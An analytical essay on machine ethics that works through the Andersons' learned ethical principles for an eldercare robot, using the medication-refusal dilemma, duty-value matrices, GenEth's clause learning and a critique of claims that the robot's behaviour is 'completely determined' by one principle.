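# Formal ethical principles and the behaviour of social robots in care

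## Care robots, ethical principles and the claim of complete determination

A care robot is a social or assistive robot that helps, reminds, monitors or keeps company with a person receiving care, often an older person at home or in a residential facility. Machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave towards people, has used such robots as a test case since the 2000s. One proposal is to give the robot a formal ethical principle, an explicit rule precise enough for a computer to apply, that identifies which of two actions is ethically preferable. It is easiest to judge how much such a rule can settle by looking at a particular case, and researchers have repeatedly returned to the same one.

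### The medication dilemma

An elderly woman lives alone with a robot that keeps track of her medicines. When the robot reminds her that a dose is due, she snoozes the reminder. She acknowledges the next reminder but does not take the medicine, which the robot can detect fairly accurately. A care worker elsewhere reviews the robot's log a few times a week, so a day or two may pass before anyone else notices.

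*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes three options for a care robot when a patient refuses her medicine. The robot can report the missed dose to the care worker at once, which gets her help quickly but takes the decision away from her. It can log the missed dose and reset the timer, which respects her choice but leaves her without the treatment. Or it can remind her again, which urges her to take the medicine but still leaves the decision to her. Ramanayake and Nallur add that a robot that only keeps reminding her has in effect accepted her refusal.

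The case originally concerned a health professional whose competent adult patient rejects a recommended treatment (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). The professional must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. For the right answers, Anderson, Anderson and Armen relied on Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), a work of bioethics, and on the judgement of Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher in their team. She and the computer scientist Michael Anderson then adapted the problem to a reminder system, where notifying a supervisor replaces the doctor's trying again (*How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, 2009).

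The substitution makes some moral difference, because a doctor who tries again argues with the patient face to face, whereas a robot that notifies a supervisor brings in a third person, perhaps against the patient's wishes. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot treats an immediate report as equal to disobeying the resident, which is much harsher than a second conversation.

The dilemma in machine ethics stipulates a competent patient, although the book it derives from, *Deciding for Others*, is mainly about people who are not competent to decide for themselves. Buchanan and Brock (1986), in an article also called *Deciding for Others*, had already dealt with elderly people who lack this competence. The book is still relevant to a competent patient because it analyses at length what competence is. *Decision-Making Capacity to Refuse Treatment at the End of Life* credits Buchanan and Brock with separating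 a minimal standard (roughly, the person can express a choice), an outcome standard (the choice is reasonable) and a process standard (the person reasons adequately in reaching it). A woman who leaves her tablet because she has thought about the side effects and dislikes them might meet the process standard but fail the outcome standard. The robot has detected that she missed a dose but has no information about her reasons.

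### Safe by design, or able to reason about ethics

Reminding patients to take their medicine is only one of the jobs a care robot might do. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer when necessary. They also imagined a day for such a robot in an assisted-living facility. It charges its batteries in a corner, makes rounds offering to fetch a drink or carry a message, looks for a nurse when a resident is in distress, and stops what it is doing at ten o'clock because someone's medicine is due. None of these tasks looks like a moral problem by itself, but together they become one because the robot can do only one at a time.

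A designer can make a robot like this safe without giving it any representation of ethics. She might limit it to two reminders per dose and have it send a message after the second. The numbers reflect her judgement about harm and autonomy, but the software contains only the numbers. Machine ethicists call such a robot an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent holds duties or principles as data and computes its action from them.

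One argument for giving robots explicit ethical principles is that they can help in situations designers did not foresee. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) object that designers have mostly blocked unacceptable behaviour case by case and in advance, often limiting what the machine can usefully do. A principle also gives people something to inspect when they ask why the robot acted as it did. However, Ramanayake and Nallur note that some researchers see no value in explicitly ethical machines. An explicit principle also does not by itself make a robot behave better. A robot with two fixed thresholds might act exactly like one with a learned principle whenever the two have been observed.

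### Duties that pull apart

Most of the principles discussed here are based on the work of the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that ethics rests on several prima facie duties rather than one absolute rule. Each duty binds us unless a weightier one overrides it in a given case. Anderson and colleagues summarise his list as seven duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends for wrongs), gratitude (returning favours), justice (treating people as they deserve), beneficence (doing the most good), non-maleficence (doing the least harm) and self-improvement.

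Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) keeps three of these, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, and adds respect for the patient's autonomy. The medication dilemma involves all four except justice. Anderson and colleagues adopt an account in which a decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain, the effects of drugs or irrational fear. This standard may be too demanding for many people in care. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* discusses Beauchamp and Childress's requirement that an autonomous decision be intentional. Read strictly, the requirement would mean that no decision by a person with a reduced ability to plan is autonomous, which the article rejects as counterintuitive. Under that reading, if the woman with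 the untaken tablet had early dementia, the robot would have no autonomous decision to respect.

A list of duties does not by itself determine what someone should do. Anderson and Anderson give an example. You have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today, but as you leave, a friend rings to ask for a lift because her car has broken down, and you owe her a favour. Fidelity supports clearing the gutters, gratitude supports giving the lift, and beneficence supports both. Ross advised relying on intuition about the particular case. The Andersons reply that people may have no intuition, may have differing ones, or may favour whichever duty suits them, and that a machine has no intuitions to consult.

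They also charge Ross's theory with inconsistency, since one duty can recommend an action that another condemns. This seems too strong. A prima facie duty is only one consideration in deciding what to do, so two of them can conflict without contradiction. The charge of incompleteness does hold, at least for anyone who has to write a program.

Scoring the duties helps less than one might expect. In the 2006 work, each action received a whole-number duty value from −2 (a serious violation of the duty) to +2 (its fullest satisfaction). One patient in that study refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds, although it would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Another has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have the disease. The ethicists accept the first refusal and challenge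 the second.

| Patient and action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Antibiotic: accept refusal (preferred) | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy: try again (preferred) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Chemotherapy: accept refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Adding up the scores gives the wrong answer for the antibiotic, because trying again scores 3 and accepting scores −2. Giving autonomy more weight can correct this, but no set of positive weights gives the right answer for both this patient and the one refusing chemotherapy. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the antibiotic refusal scores higher only if 3*c* is greater than 4(*a* + *b*), which means *c* must be more than a third larger than *a* + *b*. Challenging the chemotherapy refusal scores higher only if *c* is less than *a* + *b*.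 Ranking the duties in a fixed order also fails. If autonomy comes first, the doctor wrongly accepts the cancer patient's refusal, and if non-maleficence or beneficence comes first, she wrongly overrides the religious patient's. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot capture how the duties relate, and these two cases are enough to show it, given the scores. A workable principle has to take into account how far apart two actions are on each duty.

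The scores depend on why the patient refuses. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, retells the antibiotic case with the same illness and drug but the opposite answer, because in his version the patient may not foresee the consequences and so is not deciding fully autonomously.

### Where the ethics comes from, and what it is allowed to do

Ramanayake and Nallur sort the methods for putting such ethics into a robot by the source of the ethical content. In a top-down approach, designers encode the content in advance from a moral theory or a legal code. The woman's robot might have a rule to tell the care worker immediately about any dose she acknowledges but does not take. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns from interaction or supervision without a guiding theory, so the robot might learn from a record of what carers did in many such episodes. A hybrid approach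 combines the two.

Top-down rules have to cover whatever may happen in elder care, which is unpredictable, and they multiply. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting a self-driving car to one locality would take nearly 200 ordered rules. A bottom-up system adapts more easily, but the method doesn't guarantee that what it learns is ethical. Ramanayake and Nallur class the Andersons' work as hybrid, which is accurate for how it was built, since the duties come from moral theory and the principle that balances them comes from ethicists' verdicts on cases. However, the learning takes place while the designers are building the software, so the robot that the patient meets applies a finished rule.

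Ethical principles may determine a robot's action or only rule some actions out. Nallur describes rule-based ethical governors, which are software layers that allow or disallow a proposed plan, and constraint techniques, which specify what must not happen. A rule against physically restraining the resident is a sensible constraint, but it leaves open all three options in the medication dilemma. A part of the software with no ethical content would then determine whether the robot reports her or leaves her alone. Anderson and Anderson want an ethical principle to determine that choice, because ethical behaviour includes doing good things as well as avoiding bad ones. Their principle compares actions in pairs, and a program can use it to rank the actions and select the highest.

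A robot that ranks its available actions and takes the best one will still act when all of them are bad. Prohibitions can at least make it stop, though stopping may be the worst outcome for a person who needs help.

### "Completely determined"

In February 2017, at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in San Francisco, the Andersons and Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute, made the strongest claim yet for selection. *A Value Driven Agent* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) presents a simulated eldercare robot that ranks all its listed actions by a learned principle, and describes the robot's behaviour as "completely determined by an ethical principle". The phrase has at least three possible meanings, which differ greatly in strength.

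On the weakest reading of the claim, the selection reading, somebody supplies a list of actions with a value for each action on each duty, and the principle determines which one the robot performs. This is closest to the roboticists' own explanation. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, a poster by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, says that the robot's behaviour at any given time is determined by sorting the actions by ethical preference and choosing the highest ranked. On this reading, the claim would fail if, in some situation, the principle left two different actions at the top or ranked actions in a circle.

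On the valuation reading, the principle also fixes the numbers it works on. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz from April 2017, shows a situation in which notifying an overseer scores −2 on respect for autonomy and warning the patient scores −1. The principle compares such numbers but does not produce them. Anderson and Anderson list assigning values to each action as a separate requirement of their method. A defender could answer that the principle and the values are not wholly independent, because the learning procedure develops the duties and the range of possible values together with the principle as ethicists supply cases. That is true of the range, but it does not explain why notifying the overseer scores −2 for a particular patient at a particular time.

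On the whole-behaviour reading, the principle determines everything the robot does. It would have to determine how the robot interprets its situation, since the values depend on its perceptions (true-or-false statements such as "refused medication" or "low battery"). It would also have to determine which actions the robot can choose from. The slides show six: charge, remind, engage, warn, notify and seek a task. Even after the principle selects "remind", the robot may speak gently or sharply, from the doorway or at the bedside, alone with the woman or in front of her visitors. If two robots could share a principle and differ in these ways, the whole-behaviour reading is false, and the differences might matter to her as much as the choice of action.

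The 2017 robot existed in simulation; *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both a simulated and a physical version. Researchers in this field use simulation in two ways. Ramanayake and Nallur study a robot's behaviour by simulating it in a flat with a resident, a program that stands in for the person receiving care. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, whose work Nallur describes, built a simulation into the robot itself. Every few seconds, their humanoid robot ran a model of itself and its surroundings to predict the results of its planned action, and it changed its goals if it predicted harm to a person. If the model of the person is wrong, researchers using the first kind of simulation draw the wrong conclusion about the robot, while a robot using the second kind may itself do the wrong thing.

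## A robot that ranks every action by one learned principle

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Vincent Berenz call their method case-supported, principle-based behaviour. Ethicists judge particular cases, and a program generalises from their judgements to a principle. The robot then repeatedly applies the principle to the actions open to it. Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University later joined the Andersons to formalise how the robot applies the principle. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) gives every number in one of the robot's decisions, so a reader can redo the decision by hand.

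### From perceptions to an action

The robot first reduces its sensor readings and any information entered in advance to ten perceptions. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, converts these perceptions into an action matrix. This is a table of duty values with a row for each action and a column for each duty. The robot uses the principle to compare the rows two at a time, and a sorting routine uses the comparisons to rank the actions. The robot then carries out the top action. It can repeat this process about ten times a second.

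The ten perceptions are low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. The robot has six actions:

- **Charge:** recharge the battery until it is sufficiently full.
- **Remind:** tell the patient that a medicine is due, fetch it and bring it to her.
- **Engage:** approach a patient who has not moved for a certain time.
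- **Warn:** tell the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if she keeps refusing the medicine or does not respond to it.
- **Notify:** contact the overseer after a warning has brought no positive response.
- **Seek task:** return to a position where the robot can wait for something to do.

The seven duties are to honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The project's ethicist developed them for this robot and these six actions, and they differ greatly from Ross's list. Maintaining readiness mostly means keeping the battery charged, and two other duties concern a patient who sits still or does not answer.

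The same ethicist supplied the examples behind the decision tree, each pairing a situation with the correct action matrix. Her judgement therefore shapes both the principle, through the cases used to produce it, and the duty values, through these examples. The phrase "completely determined by an ethical principle" omits her influence on the duty values.

The highest-ranked action is a goal. Anderson and Anderson explain in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that the robot achieves it through a series of further actions, which they do not count as ethically significant in themselves. If several actions tie for first place, the robot may take any of them.

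### Earlier versions

The Andersons had worked towards this robot for more than a decade. The project list on their website, Machine Ethics, begins in 2004 with Jeremy, a program based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. MedEthEx followed in 2006 and learned to balance three duties in the doctor's version of the medication dilemma. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) then presented a system for eldercare, named for "ethical eldercare". GenEth, the program that learns principles, dates from 2012 to 2014. The value-driven robot followed in 2017, and the later article on it by Anderson and colleagues appeared online in 2018 and in print in the Proceedings of the IEEE in 2019.

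An earlier robot in this line obtained its duty values differently. According to Anderson and Anderson, an overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours before that harm would occur. The overseer also entered the greatest good expected from the medicine and the number of hours before the patient would lose it. The program used this information to calculate how the duty values rose or fell over time.

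In the Andersons' imagined day in an assisted-living facility, a resident is busy talking when the robot reminds him to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He says he will take it later, and the robot accepts this because little good is at stake and respect for his autonomy outweighs it. Later he ignores a second reminder. By then, according to his doctor, he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. The values have changed, so the same principle now leads the robot to fetch a nurse.

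None of the value-driven robot's ten perceptions records what a medicine is for or how soon missing a dose causes harm. In Liao and colleagues' formal version, the perceptions alone determine the action matrix, so two refusals with the same perceptions receive the same duty values, whether the woman has declined a mild painkiller or a heart drug. The designers could add a perception for serious medicines, but they would also need new examples for the decision tree.

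### Comparing two actions

The comparison is easiest to follow with two actions and two duties. Anderson and Anderson take a robot whose patient is refusing her medicine and ask whether it should notify an overseer. Keeping quiet violates the duty to minimise harm by one degree and satisfies the duty to respect autonomy by one degree, which gives the pair (−1, 1). Notifying the overseer gives (1, −1). Subtracting the first pair from the second, duty by duty, gives the duty differentials:

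(1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. In this example preventing harm matters more, so notifying is the right action and the difference, (2, −2), is a positive case. Subtracting in the other order gives (−2, 2), a negative case, because it puts the wrong action first.

A clause sets a minimum for each duty differential, and a pair of actions satisfies the clause only by reaching every minimum. A principle is a list of clauses joined by "or", so satisfying any one of them is enough. For *n* duties and *m* clauses, the principle ranks action *a*₁ at least as high as action *a*₂ if

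(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

where Δdᵢ is the value of duty *i* for *a*₁ minus its value for *a*₂, and vᵢ,ⱼ is the minimum for that duty in clause *j*. If the principle holds in both directions, neither action is ethically preferable.

This form can handle the two patients for whom no set of positive weights worked, the man refusing an antibiotic on religious grounds and the cancer patient refusing chemotherapy. One clause could require an advantage of at least 3 on autonomy. Accepting the antibiotic refusal satisfies it, because that is 3 better on autonomy. Another clause could require an advantage of at least 1 on non-maleficence and a loss of no more than 2 on autonomy. Challenging the chemotherapy refusal satisfies that one, because it is 2 better on non-maleficence and 2 worse on autonomy. The wrong answer satisfies neither clause in either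 case. Clauses can do this because they can treat a loss of 3 on autonomy differently from a loss of 2, while a weight makes every point worth the same amount.

### How GenEth learns a principle

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) builds such lists of clauses in a dialogue with an ethicist. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The ethicist enters the positive cases, and the program creates the negative ones by swapping the two actions. The program then searches for a principle that covers every positive case (completeness) and no negative case (consistency). A principle covers a case if at least one of its clauses holds for that case.

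Suppose there is only one duty, with values from −1 to +1, so that differentials run from −2 to +2. GenEth begins with a minimum of −2, which every pair of actions meets. The ethicist enters a positive case with a differential of +2, and the program adds its mirror image at −2. Raising the minimum to −1 excludes the negative case and keeps the positive one, so the program stops. A minimum of +2 would also separate the two cases, but the principle would then cover only the case already entered. With the lower minimum, the principle also gives the right answer for a differential of +1, which the ethicist never entered.

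However, a minimum of −1 also allows a differential of 0, where the actions are equal and neither should be preferred. If the ethicist adds such pairs as negative cases, the minimum rises to +1. This is why the Andersons call the principle's results for untested cases provisional.

When there are several duties, raising a minimum to exclude a negative case may also exclude a positive one. GenEth then starts a new clause with every minimum at its lowest possible value and raises them until the clause covers no negative cases but still covers at least one positive case that earlier clauses missed. It adds clauses until they cover every positive case.

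The program starts with no duties. In a companion paper, Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, the ethicist teaches it the medication dilemma through four cases, each a choice between "notify" and "do not notify".

In the first case, the patient refuses her medicine and will come to harm unless she takes it at a particular time. The ethicist says that the robot should notify the overseer, because not doing so involves harm. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm and prompts the ethicist to confirm it.

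The second medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, so the ethicist judges that the robot should not notify anyone. She enters benefit as the relevant feature, and it is absent from the action she prefers, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. She rejects this, and the program changes it to a duty to maximise benefit. The preferred action is now worse on the only duty, which is not permitted in GenEth, so the program prompts her for another reason to stay silent. She answers that silence respects the patient's autonomy. The program adds a duty to respect autonomy and prompts her to reconsider the first case in light of it.

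In the third case, the medicine would bring considerable benefit, such as ending debilitating symptoms, and the ethicist wants the robot to notify. At first she gives this case the same numbers as the second, although her verdict is the opposite. GenEth detects the contradiction, and she resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2.

The patient in the fourth case does not respond. Her medicine would bring only a small benefit, as in the second case, but the ethicist thinks that somebody should know she is not answering. This produces another contradiction, which the ethicist resolves by adding a duty to maximise interaction.

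The final principle has four clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

- It is at least 1 better on harm.
- It is at least 1 better on interaction.
- It is at least 3 better on benefit.
- It is at most 1 worse on harm, autonomy and interaction, and at most 3 worse on benefit.

The last clause lets a patient refuse a medicine of small benefit without the robot reporting it to the overseer. Notifying the overseer would be 2 points worse on autonomy, which the clause does not permit, and in such a case notifying does not satisfy any of the other clauses.

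GenEth can detect that two judgements conflict, but the ethicist decides how to reconcile them. She could have resolved the third case by adding a new duty, such as relief of suffering, instead of widening the scale for benefit. That would have added a column to the table of duties, and later cases would have needed a value in it. The duties, scales and clauses all depend on a sequence of such choices. GenEth also generalised only modestly, producing four clauses from four cases.

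Before the fourth case, the principle gave the same answers as MedEthEx on this kind of dilemma. The Andersons count this as a first validation, because MedEthEx started with its duties and scales built in, while GenEth learned them from the dialogue. The match is good evidence that the learning procedure works as intended. But the same team supplied the ethical judgements for both programs, so it is not evidence that those judgements are correct.

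The Andersons chose inductive logic programming over other kinds of machine learning partly because ethicists agree on few cases. They also want rules that people can read. They reject support vector machines, a statistical method for sorting examples into classes, because the resulting models have almost no explanatory power. They found that a decision tree trained on the same cases produced a rule that covered fewer new cases and was harder to follow. The value-driven robot uses a decision tree to assign duty values, but not to compare actions.

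### The refused medicine in numbers

Liao and colleagues' example is a version of the medication dilemma. It is time for the woman's medicine, the robot has reminded her, she has refused, and the robot is fully charged. These four perceptions are true and the other six are false. The decision tree gives every action a 0 for interaction and for immobility. The rest of the action matrix is:

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
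|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A 1 under "Harm" means that the action helps to minimise harm.

Only warning her and notifying the overseer address the harm of a missed dose. Both reduce her autonomy, and notifying reduces it more. A warning should count as some loss of autonomy under the account the Andersons adopted for MedEthEx, because it is a form of outside pressure.

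Adding up the rows would not settle the matter. Charging, warning and seeking a task each total −1, notifying totals −2, engaging −3 and reminding −4. The principle has to separate the three leaders, and it has ten clauses for the purpose:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
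| 2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Each number is the minimum allowed differential, meaning the first action's value minus the second's. A minimum of −4 restricts nothing, because duty values run from −2 to +2 and no differential can be lower. Under clause 5, an action ranks at least as high as another if it is no worse on any duty except readiness, where it may be at most one point worse.

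Clause 7 matters most in this example. It applies when the first action is at least one point better on harm, no more than one point worse on commitments, no more than two points worse on good and no worse on immobility. Like clauses 1, 8 and 10, it sets no limit on the loss of autonomy.

To find out whether "warn" belongs at the top, subtract each of the other rows from its row:

| Warn minus | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility | Clauses satisfied |
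|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Seek task | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 7 |
| Charge | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 7, 10 |
| Engage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 7, 10 |
| Remind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 7, 8, 10 |

Warning ranks above notifying because it is one point better on autonomy and equal on every other duty. It ranks above the other four actions because it is two points better on harm.

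The principle must also reject each comparison in reverse, or the result would be a tie. Reversing the signs gives the last four rows −2 for harm. Clauses 3 to 10 all require at least 0 for harm, and clauses 1 and 2 require an advantage on immobility that none of these actions has. Subtracting the values for warning from those for notifying gives −1 for autonomy and 0 for every other duty. Every clause that permits a loss of autonomy requires a gain on another duty, so none applies.

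The same calculation for the remaining pairs gives the full order for this situation, with no ties: warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. Sorting requires that the comparisons never form a cycle, and one example cannot show that this holds in general.

The closest comparison is between warning and seeking a task. Warning scores two points lower for good, the most that clause 7 permits. If the decision tree had given "seek task" a 2 for good, no clause would have ranked either action above the other.

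Notifying the overseer ranks second, behind warning, even though it has the worst autonomy score in the matrix, because under clause 7 autonomy doesn't count once an action does better on harm. If the designers had left "warn" off the list, the robot would have gone straight to the overseer after a single refusal. The woman gets a second chance because the list includes this milder action and the ethicist's examples gave it −1 for autonomy instead of −2.

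Slides that Anderson and colleagues presented in April 2017 contain the matrix for a different situation, in which the robot chooses to remind the patient. Reminding has +1 for honouring commitments and every other action has −1. The harm column contains only zeros. Adding up each action's values would again produce a three-way tie at −1, this time between charging, reminding and seeking a task.

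Clause 8 is enough to rank "remind" first. It requires an advantage of at least one point on commitments, and reminding has a two-point advantage over each of the other actions. Reminding is two points worse than charging on readiness, where the clause allows a loss of three. It is also two points worse than seeking a task on good, where the clause allows a loss of two. No other action can outrank reminding, because no clause permits a loss of more than one point on commitments.

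After the refusal, reminding drops from first place to last. Its value for commitments falls from +1 to −1, and the values in the harm column, which was empty, now favour warning and notifying. The same ten clauses apply to both matrices, so the difference in the robot's behaviour comes entirely from the decision tree.

### Explaining a choice by clause, case and argument

The clause that ranked one action above another contains a reason for the choice. If the woman asks why the robot warned her instead of calling the overseer, the answer from clause 5 is that warning her showed more respect for her autonomy and was no worse on any other duty.

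GenEth keeps a database linking each clause to the cases it covers, and a user can display all of them. In the medication dilemma, the clause about interaction is linked to the case of the patient who would not respond. A robot that notified an overseer because of this clause could also cite that case, and the ethicist's judgement of it, as a reason. Anderson and Anderson call this justification by analogy.

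This kind of analogy depends only on the numbers. Two cases fall under the same clause if their differentials reach the same minimums, even if a thoughtful person would find the patients very different. One patient might be silent because she is asleep and another because she is angry with the robot. Still, the link lets a critic look at the original case and ask whether it really resembles the one she is examining.

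Liao and colleagues write that the existing version of the value-driven robot could not explain its actions, because too much of the relevant knowledge was implicit in the software. They make the ten clauses and the duty values explicit, but leave connecting the clauses to their source cases for future work.

Their contribution is to restate the decision as a set of arguments that attack one another, using assumption-based argumentation. An argument for an action assumes that its ethical consequences, meaning its row in the action matrix, are acceptable. For example, the argument for charging is that its consequences are acceptable, so the robot should charge. An argument for another action can attack that assumption if a clause ranks the other action's consequences higher. Clause 7 ranks warning above charging, so accepting the consequences of warning means rejecting those of charging.

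In the refused-medicine example, there are arguments for four actions: charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task. Warning attacks the other three, notifying attacks charging and seeking a task, and seeking a task attacks charging, but nothing attacks warning. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members do not attack each other and they defend one another against every outside attack. Here the only acceptable set that includes every argument it defends consists of the argument for warning and the three arguments by which warning defeats the other actions.

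Liao and colleagues prove that the method justifies exactly the actions that the robot's sorting could put first, so its benefit is a better explanation. A sorted list shows that charging came fourth, whereas the arguments show which actions defeated it and why. Warning defeated charging because reducing harm was preferable to maintaining readiness, even at some cost to autonomy. The duty to do good doesn't affect this comparison, because both actions violate it equally.

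The explanation is useful only if it cites the right clause. Liao and colleagues list clauses 5 and 8 as the reasons charging ranks above engaging, but only clause 5 applies. Clause 8 requires an advantage on commitments, and the two actions are equal there. The order of the actions does not change, but a robot that cited both clauses would give the patient a false reason.

A shortcut in the reconstruction could matter more. Reminding and engaging have no arguments in the example because they satisfy no duty, and Liao and colleagues treat such actions as less preferable from the start. This is correct for these two actions but not in general. Standing still with no consequences, for example, would score 0 on every duty. Clause 5 ranks it above charging, which scores −1 on both harm and good, and no clause ranks charging above it. If these were the only two actions, the principle would select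 standing still, but the reconstruction would contain an argument only for charging. The proof of equivalence needs an extra condition to exclude such cases.

The reconstruction also allows the robot to reason about its perceptions, which the original version accepted as facts. For example, the sensors may report that the battery is low, fully charged and faulty. Under one rule, a low battery is not fully charged, and under another, a fully charged battery is not low unless it is faulty. Because the battery is faulty, the second rule does not apply, so the robot keeps "low battery" and drops "fully charged". The decision tree then produces a new matrix in which charging satisfies the duty of readiness to degree 2. Applying the ten clauses to this matrix, the robot still warns the woman first.

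Designers could write similar rules for other doubtful perceptions. If the woman said she would take the tablet after lunch and the robot mistakenly recorded a refusal, a suitable rule might remove the mistake before it affected the duty values. She has no similar way to challenge the values themselves. In Liao and colleagues' system, only the consequences assigned to one action can defeat those assigned to another. She might be right that missing this tablet does her no harm, but the system contains no argument she could use to say so.

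## What formal analysis shows the principle does and does not settle

The woman cannot dispute the duty values, so it matters how far those values and the ten clauses determine what the robot does. Anderson and colleagues supplied a standard for judging this in 2006, before they had a robot, when they listed four qualities of a good theory of right action. The theory should be consistent, so that it never counts the same action in the same circumstances as both right and wrong, and complete, so that it specifies how to act in any dilemma. It should also be practical, meaning that we can follow it, and it should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argued that Ross's list of duties can fail on all four counts, and they intended their learned principles to do better.

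### Complete and consistent for which cases?

GenEth is designed to produce a principle that is complete and consistent only in the narrower machine-learning sense, meaning that it covers every positive training case and no negative one. Liao and colleagues claim no more than this for the value-driven robot, whose principle they describe as complete and consistent "with respect to its training cases". This does not guarantee that the principle will resolve every dilemma the robot might meet.

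For MedEthEx, the earlier program that advised doctors on refused treatment, the two meanings happen to coincide. The doctor has two options and three duties to weigh, and the scoring rules allow only 18 different cases. Accepting the refusal is 3 points better on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 2 points better if it is not. Trying again is 0, 2 or 4 points better on non-maleficence, and likewise on beneficence. From four of these cases the program learned four clauses. One action is preferable to the other if it is

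- at least 3 better on autonomy;
- at most 1 worse on non-maleficence, 3 worse on beneficence and 1 worse on autonomy;
- at least 1 better on non-maleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy; or
- at least 3 better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy.

Working through all 18 cases by hand gives exactly one answer for each. The doctor accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals. She challenges seven of the other nine and accepts the two in which no harm and little or no benefit is at stake. Within this small domain, the principle also meets the stronger standard.

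The value-driven robot has six actions and seven duties. If each duty runs from −2 to +2, each differential can take nine values, and two actions can differ in 9⁷ ways, or about 4.8 million. Ethicists could judge only a tiny fraction of these, so the robot's behaviour depends almost entirely on how the clauses apply to cases no ethicist has judged.

Clause 5 gives some reassurance by guaranteeing that an action at least as good as another on every duty never ranks strictly below it. A computer can also apply the principle easily, since comparing all six actions in both directions takes at most 2,100 checks of a number against a minimum. GenEth guarantees that the principle agrees with the intuitions of the ethicist who entered the cases, but only on those cases, and any wider agreement with intuition has to be established empirically.

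### Ties between actions

Two actions tie when each satisfies a clause against the other, and Liao and colleagues say that the principle then gives no justification for choosing between them. Ties are possible only because they take satisfying a clause to mean being "preferable or equal". Under the Andersons' own definition, where it means being strictly preferable, a tie would be a contradiction.

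One of Liao and colleagues' examples contains a tie that they do not mention. When the robot works out that its battery is low and faulty, charging scores 2 for readiness and −1 for good, while seeking a task scores −1 for readiness and 1 for good. The two are equal on the other five duties. Charging is therefore 3 points better on readiness and 2 points worse on good, which is just enough to satisfy clause 9, while the reverse differences for seeking a task are just enough to satisfy clause 4. Liao and colleagues state that the comparisons are the same as when the battery was full, but seeking a task clearly beat charging in that situation. The slip does not affect the robot's choice, because warning the woman still ranks first. If these two had been the leading actions, the principle would have allowed the robot to seek a task instead of charging, even though its battery was failing.

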